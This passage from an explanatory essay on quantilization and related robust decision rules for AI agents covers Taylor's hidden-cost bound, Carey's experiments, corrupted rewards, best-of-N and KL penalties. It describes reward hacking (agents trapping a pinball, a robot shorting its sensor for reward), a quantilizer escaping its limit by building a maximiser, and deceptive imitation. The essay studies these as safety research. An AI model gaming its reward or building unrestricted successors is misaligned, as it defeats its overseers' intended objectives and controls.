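A more practical approach uses past cases to decide which possibilities an agent may ignore. It produces a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 98%. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an agent knows only that its sets include the truth with probability 1 − α, where α is less than 1/2, it should choose the action with the best worst case within the set.

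In their medical example, a model examines a chest X-ray. These are the utilities that they assign:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the model gives a patient a 90% chance of being normal, an 8% chance of COVID-19 and a 1% chance of each of the two other conditions. Taking no action has an expected utility of about 9, the highest of the four actions. But a 98% prediction set contains both normal and COVID-19, and taking no action is worth 0 for a patient with COVID-19. More tests are worth at least 4 in either case, so the agent orders them.

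The agent's objective is a low quantile of utility, known in finance as value at risk. Kiyani and colleagues prove that even an agent that knew the full distribution could reach its best policy for this objective by applying maximin to suitably designed prediction sets. Their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, uses the model's probabilities to design the sets and then adjusts a single parameter on cases with known answers. The promised coverage holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the sets are then less useful.

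They compared Risk-Averse Calibration with a method that calibrated the same model's probabilities and then maximised expected utility. The second method had the highest average utility, but it took no action for more than 60% of the patients who had COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration with α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%. In a test on film recommendations with α = 0.05, it reduced the number of bad recommendations by 75% and average utility by 15%.

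The guarantee holds only on average over cases, and only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. The method can achieve 98% coverage overall while covering some kinds of patient much less often. This may be by design, since the method concentrates coverage on the cases where it reduces performance least. Kiyani and colleagues note that the method could be extended to chosen groups of patients. Like other quantile rules, it sets no limit on how bad the remaining 2% of cases can be.

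### Where the limit comes from

All these rules replace a doubtful probability with another number that the agent may doubt just as much. For example, an agent that does not trust its estimate of 0.12 may have no more reason to trust a radius of 0.01.

In this example, choosing a radius by judgment is no easier than choosing a prior, even if the agent needs only a rough figure. The ambitious plan is the best of the four for any radius between 0.0012 and 0.059, a factor of almost 50. Relative entropy grows with the square of the error, so this is only about a sevenfold range in the size of the error. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse chose the ambitious plan for any prior spread between about 5 and 54, which is at least as wide a range.

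Calibration from data is a better reply. Suppose each plan's estimated chance of success is its observed frequency in n comparable attempts. The agent can subtract enough from each estimated value to be about 95% confident that the true value is no lower:

estimated value − 1.64 · (standard deviation of payoffs) / √n

This is roughly the ball's score with r = 1.35/n. The routine plan scores highest when n is below about 20, the ambitious plan from there to about 1,150 attempts, and the extreme plan above that. The agent has to choose a level of confidence but not a prior, and it chooses bolder plans as its evidence improves.

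*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (Li, Sutter and Kuhn, 2021) formalises the last point for data in which each observation depends on the one before. If the radius shrinks to zero slowly enough as data accumulate, the robust prediction converges to the true expected value. The agent's pessimism can therefore be temporary, but shrinking the radius gives up the fixed exponential rate that a constant radius provides.

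This kind of calibration covers sampling error but does little to account for changing conditions, unlisted outcomes or untried plans. The agent has only one chance at the extreme plan and is unlikely to have a record of even 20 similar attempts. Without one, it has to set the radius by judgment, as the critic says. A floor is easier to justify in such cases because it can reflect how large a loss the agent can withstand. But the agent still needs a range of probabilities to tell which options meet the floor.

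A limit around a best estimate also gives little protection when the estimate is badly wrong. If the agent puts the extreme plan's chance of success at 0.99, the plan's lowest expected value in a ball of radius 0.05 is about 940. The agent would keep choosing the plan until the radius reached about 3.9. At that radius it would do nothing, because it would reject the routine plan, considered alone, from a radius of 0.51. No radius would make it choose either moderate plan.

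## Quantilization in a single choice

Quantilization limits how far the agent's choices can depart from a base distribution over actions, so it can give some protection even when the agent's best estimate is badly wrong. The extreme plan makes up 1% of the base distribution and ranks first whether the agent puts the plan's chance of success at 0.12 or at 0.99. A quantilizer that samples from the top half of the base distribution therefore takes the plan 2% of the time in both cases.

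### The procedure

Jessica Taylor defined quantilization in a 2015 paper. The agent needs a base distribution p over actions, an estimated value for each action, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest.
2. It works down the ranking until the actions it has counted make up a share q of the base distribution. If the last action would take the total past q, the agent counts only as much of that action's share as it needs.
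3. It draws one action at random, in proportion to the shares it has counted.

If an action a lies entirely inside the top fraction, the agent takes it with probability p(a)/q. The agent never takes an action that lies entirely outside the top fraction, and the action on the boundary gets the remaining probability.

For q = 0.5, the top half of the base distribution over the four plans consists of the extreme plan's 1%, the ambitious plan's 29%, and 20 of the routine plan's 50 percentage points. Dividing these shares by 0.5 gives the extreme plan a 2% chance, the ambitious plan 58%, and the routine plan 40%.

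At q = 1, the agent draws from the whole base distribution, so it imitates the people or records the distribution is based on. As q approaches 0, the agent maximises estimated value among the actions in the base distribution. It never takes an action outside the base distribution, however high that action's estimated value.

### A limit on hidden cost

The action on the boundary also gets a probability of at most p(a)/q, because the agent counts only part of its share. So if P(a) is the quantilizer's chance of taking action a, then P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. Let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, the amount by which its estimated value exceeds its true value. If hidden costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up gives

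Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, for which the multiple is at most 10, and a 0.01-quantilizer, for which it is at most 100. This bound holds even if the agent doesn't know which actions have hidden costs or why. The quantilizer reaches the bound when all the hidden cost lies in the top fraction.

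The limit is low only if the base distribution's average cost is low. Suppose that one time in a billion, people take a disastrous action with a hidden cost of a billion. That adds 1 to the base distribution's average cost. A 0.01-quantilizer might take the action one time in ten million, which would add 100 to its own average cost.

### Why no other rule gets more for the same guarantee

Suppose the agent knows nothing about hidden costs except that they are never negative. It wants a rule whose expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whichever actions carry the costs. Taylor proved that no such rule has a higher estimated value than the q-quantilizer.

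The proof first establishes that a rule meeting the requirement can never take an action a with probability above p(a)/q. If it did, all the hidden cost might lie in that action, and the rule would exceed the limit. Under this cap, the agent gets the most estimated value by giving the best action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which yields the q-quantilizer.

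This explains why the agent draws at random. Choosing the ambitious plan with certainty has an estimated value of 16. But the plan has only a 29% share of the base distribution, so its hidden cost could be up to 1/0.29, or about 3.4, times the base distribution's. The 0.3-quantilizer has a higher estimated value, 16.5, and a slightly lower limit of 3.3 times. Choosing a single action is worse still when the actions form a continuum. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that each action then has zero probability under the base distribution, so nothing limits its hidden cost. Methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of estimated value and similarity to human behaviour have the same problem.

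### The four plans

We can define each plan's hidden cost as its estimated value minus the lowest expected value in its range. This is 0 for doing nothing, 1 for the routine plan, 14 for the ambitious plan and 132 for the extreme plan. Its average under the base distribution is 0.5 · 1 + 0.29 · 14 + 0.01 · 132 = 5.88.

| q | Doing nothing | Routine | Ambitious | Extreme | Estimated value | Hidden cost | Limit, 5.88/q | Lowest expected value |
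|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 29% | 1% | 9.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 62.5% | 36% | 1% | 11.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 13.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 97% | 3% | 16.5 | 17.9 | 19.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 17.6 | 25.8 | 58.8 | −8.2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 32 | 132 | 588 | −100 |

The hidden cost stays within the limit in every row. It equals the limit at q = 0.8, because the only plan the agent drops has no hidden cost. At q = 0.01 it is far below the limit, because most of the base distribution's hidden cost comes from the ambitious plan, which the agent no longer takes. This offers little reassurance, because the agent now takes the extreme plan every time.

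Reducing q always raises the estimated value here, but below 0.8 it also lowers the worst expected value. Reducing q from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 3.4 to the estimated value and 6.8 to the hidden cost. If every plan is at the bottom of its range, a 0.3-quantilizer does worse than both the base distribution and doing nothing.

An agent that trusts its ranges can do better than any of these. The earlier rule, which maximises estimated value subject to a floor of 2, selects the ambitious plan, which has an estimated value of 16. The 0.5-quantilizer has about the same lowest expected value but an estimated value of only 13.1. Quantilizing does not use information about which estimates are doubtful, so it makes most sense when the agent has no such information or does not trust it.

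The guarantee holds only before the draw, as with a floor that the agent meets by randomising. The agent also has to accept the result, because if it kept drawing until it got the plan with the highest estimated value, it would be maximising.

### Choosing q

An agent can set q based on r, the highest expected hidden cost it will accept. If the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, the agent sets q = k/r. For example, if k is 5.88 and r is 12, q is 0.49. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, objects that people know neither the hidden costs nor how much cost is too much.

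Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* removes the need to choose r. The agent knows only that its estimates are not far off on average across the base distribution, and it looks for the rule with the highest guaranteed true value. If the average error is at most k, that rule is a quantilizer, and its guarantee is

(estimated value of the q-quantilizer) − k/q

The agent picks the q for which this is highest. If no q gives a guarantee above zero, it does nothing. For the four plans, the best q depends on k as follows:

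| Average error, k | Best q | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.16 | 0.01 | takes the extreme plan |
| 0.16 to 2.56 | 0.3 | takes the ambitious plan 97% of the time and the extreme plan 3% |
| 2.56 to 8.96 | 0.8 | copies the base distribution, but never chooses to do nothing |
| above 8.96 | – | does nothing |

When k is 5.88, the best choice is q = 0.8, which guarantees an expected value of about 3.9. The agent needs only a rough estimate of k, since any value between 2.56 and 8.96 leads to the same choice. But the guarantee is modest, and imitating the base distribution would already guarantee 3.1.

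### Cutting off the top

A quantilizer can still choose the most extreme actions, which may seem odd if extreme actions are the dangerous ones. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) asks why the agent does not instead draw from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or take the action at the 99th.

Suppose an agent skips the top 1% of the base distribution over the four plans and draws from the next 30%. It takes the ambitious plan 97% of the time and the routine plan 3%, for an estimated value of 15.7. The 0.3-quantilizer has an estimated value of 16.5 and the same limit on hidden cost, so if the agent knows nothing about where the hidden costs lie, skipping the top 1% lowers the estimated value by 0.8 for no benefit. Under the ranges in the example, though, skipping it raises the lowest expected value from −1.4 to 2.2, because the extreme plan has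 by far the largest hidden cost.

Whether to cut off the top therefore depends on what the agent knows about its errors. According to one answer to the reader's question, an agent that knows how its errors are distributed can calculate the best percentile and always take the action there without randomising, though the result can be quite sensitive to small mistakes about that distribution. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme, also describes situations in which a wrong prior does a lot of damage, as it can in the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse.

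### Deriving q from the quality of the estimates

Gillen proposes setting q from a measurement of how well the agent judges value. The agent has a probability distribution over the true value of each policy, which it might learn from examples rated by people. Its surprise at a policy is −ln of the probability density it assigned to the policy's true value. The agent needs an upper limit B on its average surprise across the base distribution. To find one, it can set aside some rated examples while it learns, measure its average surprise on them afterwards, and add a margin for sampling error.

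Any rule for choosing policies raises some of them above their share of the base distribution. Let 1/q be the largest factor by which it does so. The argument that limited hidden cost then limits surprise too. Surprise can be negative, so Gillen adds a constant C to prevent this, which gives

average surprise under the rule + C ≤ (B + C)/q

The agent considers every assignment of true values to policies that satisfies this limit, and picks the rule whose lowest expected value across these assignments is highest. Selecting more strongly raises the estimated value but also loosens the limit, which makes the worst case worse. An agent with a better record can select more strongly.

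Suppose the agent's beliefs about every policy are normal with the same standard deviation, and its errors have a typical (root-mean-square) size of one standard deviation across the base distribution. An error of z standard deviations has a surprise of z²/2, measured above the lowest possible surprise. Selecting the top tenth can multiply the average surprise by ten, but because surprise grows with the square of the error, the typical error could grow only to √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations.

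If the standard deviations differ, the agent risks the most with policies whose values it is least sure of. In some of Gillen's simulated examples, the best rule therefore avoids the top-ranked policies because their estimates are too noisy. In others, the best rule is exactly a quantilizer. If the agent knows the average size of its errors rather than its average surprise, as in Taylor's version, the best rule is always a quantilizer.

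A cautious value of B makes the agent cautious. Gillen mentions a theoretical limit of about 16% on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, whose true error rate is probably about 1.8%. An agent relying on such a limit would select far less strongly than its real accuracy justified. As Gillen acknowledges, the method lets an agent optimise strongly only when it is very certain about value, so people may be tempted to bypass the method. The limit also provides little information about situations that never occur in the data, or outcomes that people cannot evaluate.

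A commenter on Gillen's post argued that almost any method of restraining an optimiser is optimal for some worst-case problem. Optimality is therefore weak support for a rule unless the agent faces the problem that the rule solves. Gillen agreed, but argued that limiting the damage from overestimates is the right problem to solve, and that the agent can measure B instead of guessing it.

### When true values can exceed the estimates

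The limit of 1/q assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so no action is better than its estimate. Carey drops this assumption and supposes the agent knows only that hidden costs average at most k across the base distribution. Negative costs count towards this average, so large gains on some actions can offset large losses on others.

Suppose the base distribution consists of two equally likely actions. The first has an estimated value of 1 but a true value of −999, and the second has an estimated value of 0 but a true value of 1,000. The first estimate is 1,000 too high and the second is 1,000 too low, so the errors average zero. A 0.5-quantilizer always takes the first action, so it never gets the gain from the second that made the base distribution acceptable.

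Quantilization still gives the best guarantee if an action's true value can exceed its estimate by at most some amount c. Adding c to every hidden cost makes them all non-negative, so the limit applies to the new figures, whose average under the base distribution is at most k + c. Subtracting c again shows that the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most

k/q + c · (1 − q)/q

Even a small c can remove the benefit of selecting. With the four plans' estimated values and an average hidden cost of 5.88, the best q is 1 when c is above about 3.1, so the agent should imitate rather than select. The extreme plan alone could be worth 88 more than its estimate.

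The result changes if an action can be worth at most c less than its estimate but any amount more. A maximiser is then guaranteed the highest estimated value minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed the base distribution's estimated value minus k. Carey shows that no other rule can guarantee more than the better of these two. A quantilizer may drop some actions entirely, so every action it keeps could be worth c less than its estimate, while large gains on the dropped actions keep the base distribution's average shortfall at k.

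Suppose an agent knows the four plans' estimated values and base shares, and knows that hidden costs average 5.88 and never exceed 20, but knows no limit on hidden gains, even from doing nothing. Maximising then guarantees at least 32 − 20 = 12, imitating guarantees about 3.1, and the 0.5-quantilizer guarantees 13.1 − 20 = −6.9. If hidden costs could reach 40, maximising would guarantee only −8, so the agent should imitate.

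If gains and losses are both unbounded, only imitating the base distribution guarantees a limit on expected loss. Any other rule takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another action less often. The first action could have a huge loss and the second a huge gain that exactly offsets it in the base distribution's average. Increasing both in proportion leaves that average unchanged but raises the rule's expected loss without limit.

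These results count against using quantilizers on open-ended tasks, where ordinary actions can have large, unforeseen effects in either direction. MIRI notes that Taylor had already identified a similar weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Quantilizers are better suited to narrower tasks. For example, in one of Carey's test problems, a pinball program should score highly without trapping the ball in a corner of the table. The score can overstate how well the program is doing if it traps the ball, but never understates it.

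Knowing the average *size* of its errors, counting underestimates and overestimates alike, would also help the agent, because gains can't offset losses in that average. Its expected hidden cost is then at most 1/q times the average, whether or not gains have a limit. But this average is harder to establish than the net average because it depends on the true value of individual actions, whereas an agent can learn the net average from a record of overall results.

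### High estimates that only bad actions reach

Even with a sound guarantee, a quantilizer can perform badly if actions with high estimates also tend to do hidden harm. In the worst case, only harmful actions get high estimates. The agent then tends to choose mediocre actions if q is large and harmful ones if q is small, and no value in between is good because choosing actions by their estimates favors the harmful ones.

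The four plans show a milder form of this problem. Hidden cost rises with estimated value throughout the ranking, and the best q raises the guarantee by only about 0.8 over imitation. A quantilizer does much better when many ordinary actions have fairly high estimates and low hidden costs, and the only dangerous ones are a few at the top.

Designers can try to create this situation, for example by asking a system to make a single paperclip, capping the utility it can get, and leaving steel and simple tools within reach. If one safe plan reaches the cap, many similar plans probably do too, so a large part of the top fraction should be safe. This relies on the designers correctly predicting that a safe plan exists, which is easier for a paperclip than for a new drug.

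The agent could instead draw from all actions whose estimates are within a set percentage of the highest, rather than from a fixed share of the base distribution. This excludes mediocre actions but removes the limit on hidden cost. Of the four plans, only the extreme one is within 25% of the highest estimate, so the agent would always choose it.

### A maximiser with a few bits of choice

One critic argues that a quantilizer is effectively a maximiser with a limited number of bits for specifying its strategy. Singling out one item from a list of 2ⁿ takes n bits. On this argument, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores about as highly as a perfect maximiser that can use only n = log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a fixed number of bits.

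The quantilizer and the maximiser can each roughly match the other. If the base distribution halves a strategy's probability for each extra bit in its description, the best strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with q at about that level does at least as well. Conversely, in a long numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, about one in every 2ⁿ is in the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the maximiser can usually name such a strategy by its position in the list, using about n bits. MIRI's researchers had already judged that restricting an AI's output was an unsatisfactory way to control it, so the critic concluded that quantilizers fail too.

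But the equivalence covers only how well the two agents score on the goal, not harms that the goal doesn't measure. The maximiser always takes the highest-scoring strategy it can describe, even if that strategy is disastrous. A quantilizer's chance of taking the same strategy is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. The first half of the argument also needs a base distribution that favours short descriptions, and one based on human behaviour may not. For example, "Build a maximiser and obey it" is short, but a person may be extremely unlikely to do it.

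The critic is right that a very small q provides little safety. The agent has about 6.6 bits of choice at q = 0.01, which is enough to make the extreme plan certain, and about 30 bits when q is one in a billion. Gillen measures optimisation power as log(1/q) and suggests that a 0.001-quantilizer based on human behaviour would be about as capable as one person in a thousand, though he warns against relying on this comparison.

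### Finding a base distribution to trust

The guarantee only limits the average cost to a multiple of the base distribution's average cost, so it means little if that average is unknown or already high. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers the most obvious source for a base distribution, a model trained to imitate human text. A user could ask the model how a good person would carry out a task, collect many answers, and pick one at random from the best.

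The post describes several ways this could go wrong. The model might imitate someone who only thinks of themselves as good. Asking for an unusually capable person gets better answers but raises the risk of harm, as with a biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics more likely. As q gets smaller, the agent might also pick an answer that the model produced by imitating a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. The post concludes that quantilizing offers little advantage over the model itself, because any gain in power comes with a loss of safety. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since the agent needs about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits, or about 1,000 samples for 10 bits.

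A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the model they draw from. They can be useful if the model is safe and the task needs only light selection. The commenter considered an unsafe base distribution a more serious problem than the trade-off between power and safety. Gillen suggests using a human imitator, or any set of policies whose outcomes people can evaluate.

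Even a safe base distribution may be of little use for difficult tasks. An answer in the discussion of cutting off the top gives the example of curing cancer, which requires something that people are unlikely to do, so an agent that does only likely things cannot achieve it. If a person would think of an adequate plan one time in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to find such a plan reliably. Its expected hidden cost could then be a million times the base distribution's. People stack blocks well all the time, so that task needs hardly any selection.

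### Successors and the temptation to lower q

A satisficing agent might also escape the limit by building a maximiser, because that is an effective way to pass its threshold. MIRI replies that building one isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If actions drawn from the base distribution hand control to a maximiser one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer's actions do so at most one time in 10,000.

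When a quantilizer redesigns itself, quantilizing limits the chance of a bad successor but gives the agent no reason to preserve its own rule. The agent ranks possible designs by estimated value, and this ranking does not favour designs that quantilize. Its protection depends entirely on dangerous designs being rare in the base distribution. People do build software that maximises whatever score they give it, so a base distribution modelled on programmers might include such designs quite often.

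Gillen accepts that quantilizers may build maximisers and suggests penalising policies that gain much more power than the designers would expect of a quantilizer. A commenter on Gillen's post said that quantilizing agents can preserve their own decision rule and cited work by Alexander Appel that was not yet public.

The people in charge of a quantilizer may weaken it by gradually lowering q. Each small reduction seems to improve performance, and the harm may not appear until q is low enough for a dangerous action to become likely. For the four plans, lowering q from 0.3 to 0.1 triples the chance of the extreme plan, to 10%, and raises estimated value by only 1.1. An operator who saw only good results at 0.1 might then try 0.01, which makes the extreme plan certain. Gillen hopes that people will be less tempted to change q if it comes from a measurement of the agent's accuracy rather than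 from someone's judgment.

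## Quantilization and its relatives in sequences and trained systems

The 1/q limit on hidden cost applies to a single draw. Most agents act many times, and their early actions affect their later options. A quantilizer that draws afresh at every step can drift much further from the base distribution than its value of q suggests.

### How separate choices compound

At each step, a q-quantilizer takes any given action with at most 1/q times its base probability in that situation. A history is the full sequence of actions and results, and its probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. The world produces the results in the same way whoever is acting, so only the actions differ. After T steps,

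P(history) ≤ (1/q)ᵀ · p(history)

For q = 0.5 and ten steps, the multiple is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

An agent can reach this limit. Suppose that at each step half of the base distribution's actions are bold and half are modest, that the bold ones have higher estimated values, and that disaster follows only from ten bold actions in a row. Ten actions drawn from the base distribution are all bold once in 1,024 attempts on average, but a 0.5-quantilizer applied at each step chooses ten bold actions every time, even though it never makes any single action more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution.

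To keep the overall multiple at 2 over ten steps, the agent would need a q of about 0.93 at each step, dropping only the lowest-ranked 7% of actions. Over 1,000 steps, even q = 0.99 allows a multiple of about 23,000. Language models write in tokens, which are small units of text, and an answer may contain hundreds of them. A model that quantilized each of 500 tokens at q = 0.9 could make some answers more than 10²² times as likely as they would be without quantilization.

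Compounding does no harm if the steps are separate problems whose hidden costs add up, a case Taylor considered. Ten unrelated decisions at q = 0.5 have at most twice the base distribution's total expected hidden cost. The danger comes from harms that depend on a combination of actions, such as buying chemicals that are dangerous only together.

### Drawing a whole plan at once

The agent can avoid compounding by quantilizing once over complete policies, each of which specifies what to do in every situation, and following the policy it draws to the end. The multiple is then 1/q, however many steps the policy has. If the agent draws again partway through, the multiple starts to compound again.

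This makes the agent select much less strongly for the same q. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the estimated value of each step is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. Imitation averages a total of 5. Quantilizing each step at 0.5 averages 7.5, but quantilizing whole policies at 0.5 averages only about 5.7. If the agent accepts a multiple of 1,024 in both cases, selecting whole policies does better, averaging about 8. But the agent would need to generate and rank roughly 1,000 complete policies to find one that good.

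### Rewards that are wrong in some states

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number its designers use to signal success. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states of the world. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

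The robot cannot tell from its rewards alone whether the shower reading is false or all the others are. Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be wrong in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. An agent must therefore assume something about how common the errors are.

The analysis assumes that at most m of the n states have corrupted rewards, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. It also assumes that high rewards are common, in the sense that for any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays in it. This is a form of quantilization with a uniform base distribution over states.

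At least (1 − δ) · n states pass the threshold. At worst, m of them are corrupted and worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

δ · ( 1 − m / ((1 − δ) · n) )

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(m/n), which guarantees (1 − √(m/n))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupted, the agent averages at least 0.94, so its regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions, because it may settle in a corrupted state.

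Few real tasks let an agent collect high reward by staying in one state. The alternative of drawing at random from high-reward policies gives no protection if thousands of them are routes to the shower. Everitt and colleagues instead require the candidate policies to get their reward from separate sets of states, and make the agent favour policies that collect it from many states. Their guarantee is weak if the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states. They also describe the agent as impractical, because it has to evaluate every policy.

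They tested the simple idea on a small grid with one corrupted square, which appeared to give a reward of 1 but actually gave 0. The grid also had one to four goal squares that gave 0.9, and its empty squares gave 0.1. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupted square and averaged a true reward of at most about 0.03. With four goals, the quantilising agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold. Picking uniformly at random among the four goals and the corrupted square would average 0.72.

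With one goal, a fair draw would average 0.45, but the agent got 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2 and only 0.05 at 0.8. Both thresholds allow the same two squares, so the shortfall probably came from how the agent learned and followed its policy rather than from the rule itself. The results also varied widely between runs, which is unavoidable when an agent draws only once and keeps the result.

### Penalties attached to states

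Vanessa Kosoy's version of quantilization is for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows the reward R(s) of each state s, but each state may also carry a hidden, nonnegative penalty. The agent knows only that these penalties average at most η when it follows a trusted base policy.

Let Z(s) be the share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the share for the base policy. In the worst case, all of the penalty lies in the state that the agent visits most often relative to the base policy. The agent therefore maximises

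Σ Z(s) · R(s) − η · max over s of Z(s) / Z₀(s)

If the base policy spends 5% of its time using a power saw and the agent spends 20%, the ratio is 4 and the hidden penalty could be as high as 4η. The formula has the same form as Taylor's guarantee for a single choice, with the largest ratio in place of 1/q. The ratio does not compound from one action to the next, because the limit applies to time spent in states rather than to sequences of actions.

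*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an agent can find the best such policy efficiently. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. These shares must be consistent with how the world moves from state to state, and must be zero for any state the base policy never visits. The constraints and the objective can be written as linear inequalities, so linear programming finds the exact answer in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In each state, the agent then picks actions at random in proportion to their shares.

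The agent has to know how its actions change the world, and the harm has to depend on which states the agent visits. If harm depends on the order of events, each state must include a record of what has happened so far. The limit then applies to whole histories, and the agent again has to choose among complete plans.

### Early experiments with demonstrations

In 2019, Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks. In each, the agent received a set of human demonstrations and a proxy, a score that only partly captured what the designer wanted.

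| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | distance to the right | stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot forward | 3,835 | forward lean | leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball: score without trapping the ball | 380 | game score | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

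Carey ranked the demonstrations by their proxy scores and trained a neural network to imitate those in the top fraction q. Because this method selects whole attempts, the limit does not compound over steps in theory. In practice, the network only approximates the selected demonstrations, and its mistakes can lead to situations that no demonstrator faced.

In all three tasks, the maximisers gamed the proxy and did worse than the quantilizers on the true objective. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

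These results do not follow the theory closely. Only Video Pinball, where the proxy never understates performance, met the condition for the guarantee. Quantilization helped most in Hopper, where the guarantee does not apply but people who leaned forward also tended to hop further. Selecting only the top demonstrations also left the networks with little to learn from, since the top 1% for Video Pinball is about four games.

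### Best-of-N as a bounded rule

Developers of language models often use a simpler method called best-of-N. The language model writes N answers to a prompt. A separate reward model, trained to predict how highly people or tests would rate an answer, scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer.

Best-of-N limits hidden harm in the same way as quantilization. It can return a given answer only if that answer is among the N draws, which has probability at most N times the answer's base probability. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit. If hidden harm is never negative, its average under best-of-N is therefore at most N times its average under the base distribution.

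Taylor's optimality theorem implies that, under this limit, the quantilizer's average estimate is at least as high as that of best-of-n. If estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten draws averages 10/11, or about 0.91, while a draw from the top tenth averages 0.95. Best-of-10 does worse because about 35% of the time none of its ten draws is in the top tenth.

Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer give similar results for the four plans. Best-of-10 takes the extreme plan 9.6% of the time, the ambitious plan 87.6% and the routine plan 2.8%. Its estimated value is 17.3 and its hidden cost is 24.9, compared with 17.6 and 25.8 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

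Best-of-N is also easier to carry out, because the agent does not need to know where the top tenth begins. A quantilizer can estimate that cutoff by drawing 1,000 answers and then pick one at random from the best 100, but this takes 100 times as many draws as best-of-10. Raising N weakens the protection, just as lowering q does.

### Why a small KL divergence can be dangerous

Training can change a model's behaviour directly instead of selecting among its answers. To stop the model from drifting too far, developers commonly subtract a penalty for its relative entropy from the original model, which AI researchers usually call KL divergence. If V(a) is the estimated value of answer a and p(a) its base probability, the model maximises

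Σ P(a) · V(a) − β · Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / p(a) )

The solution makes P(a) proportional to p(a) · exp(V(a)/β). Hansen and Sargent's imaginary adversary uses the same formula with the sign reversed.

KL divergence is an average, so it puts little restriction on rare answers. Suppose an answer has a base probability of one in a million and the model raises it to 1%, scaling down all the others in proportion. The divergence is

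0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08

in the natural units called nats. By comparison, best-of-10 has a divergence of about 1.4 nats when no two answers tie, yet it could raise this answer only to one in 100,000. A limit on KL divergence that allows best-of-10 also allows changes that are far more dangerous.

Whether a model has a reason to make such changes depends on the tail of the errors in its estimates. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the best one-in-a-million answers have an estimated value of 1,000, the best one-in-a-trillion answers have an estimated value of a million, and all of this value is error. Raising the first group's probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average estimate and 0.08 nats of divergence. Raising the second group's probability to 0.1% adds about 1,000 to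 the average estimate and only 0.02 nats. By going further into the tail, the model can make the average estimate arbitrarily high with arbitrarily small divergence and no gain in true value.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. This does not happen when the errors are light-tailed. If the two groups had estimated values of about 14 and 28 instead, the same changes would add only 0.14 and 0.03, so a smaller divergence would come with a smaller gain. A developer who relies on a KL penalty is therefore making an assumption about the rarest answers, where there is the least data to test it.

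### Penalising squared ratios

A chi-squared penalty restricts rare answers more strongly because it grows with the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. It is based on the coverage

C = Σ P(a)² / p(a)

which is 1 when the agent copies the base distribution. The chi-squared divergence is C − 1. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to 1% gives a divergence of about 100, compared with 0.08 nats of KL divergence.

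Coverage limits expected error through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let c(a) be the size of the error in the estimate for answer a. Then

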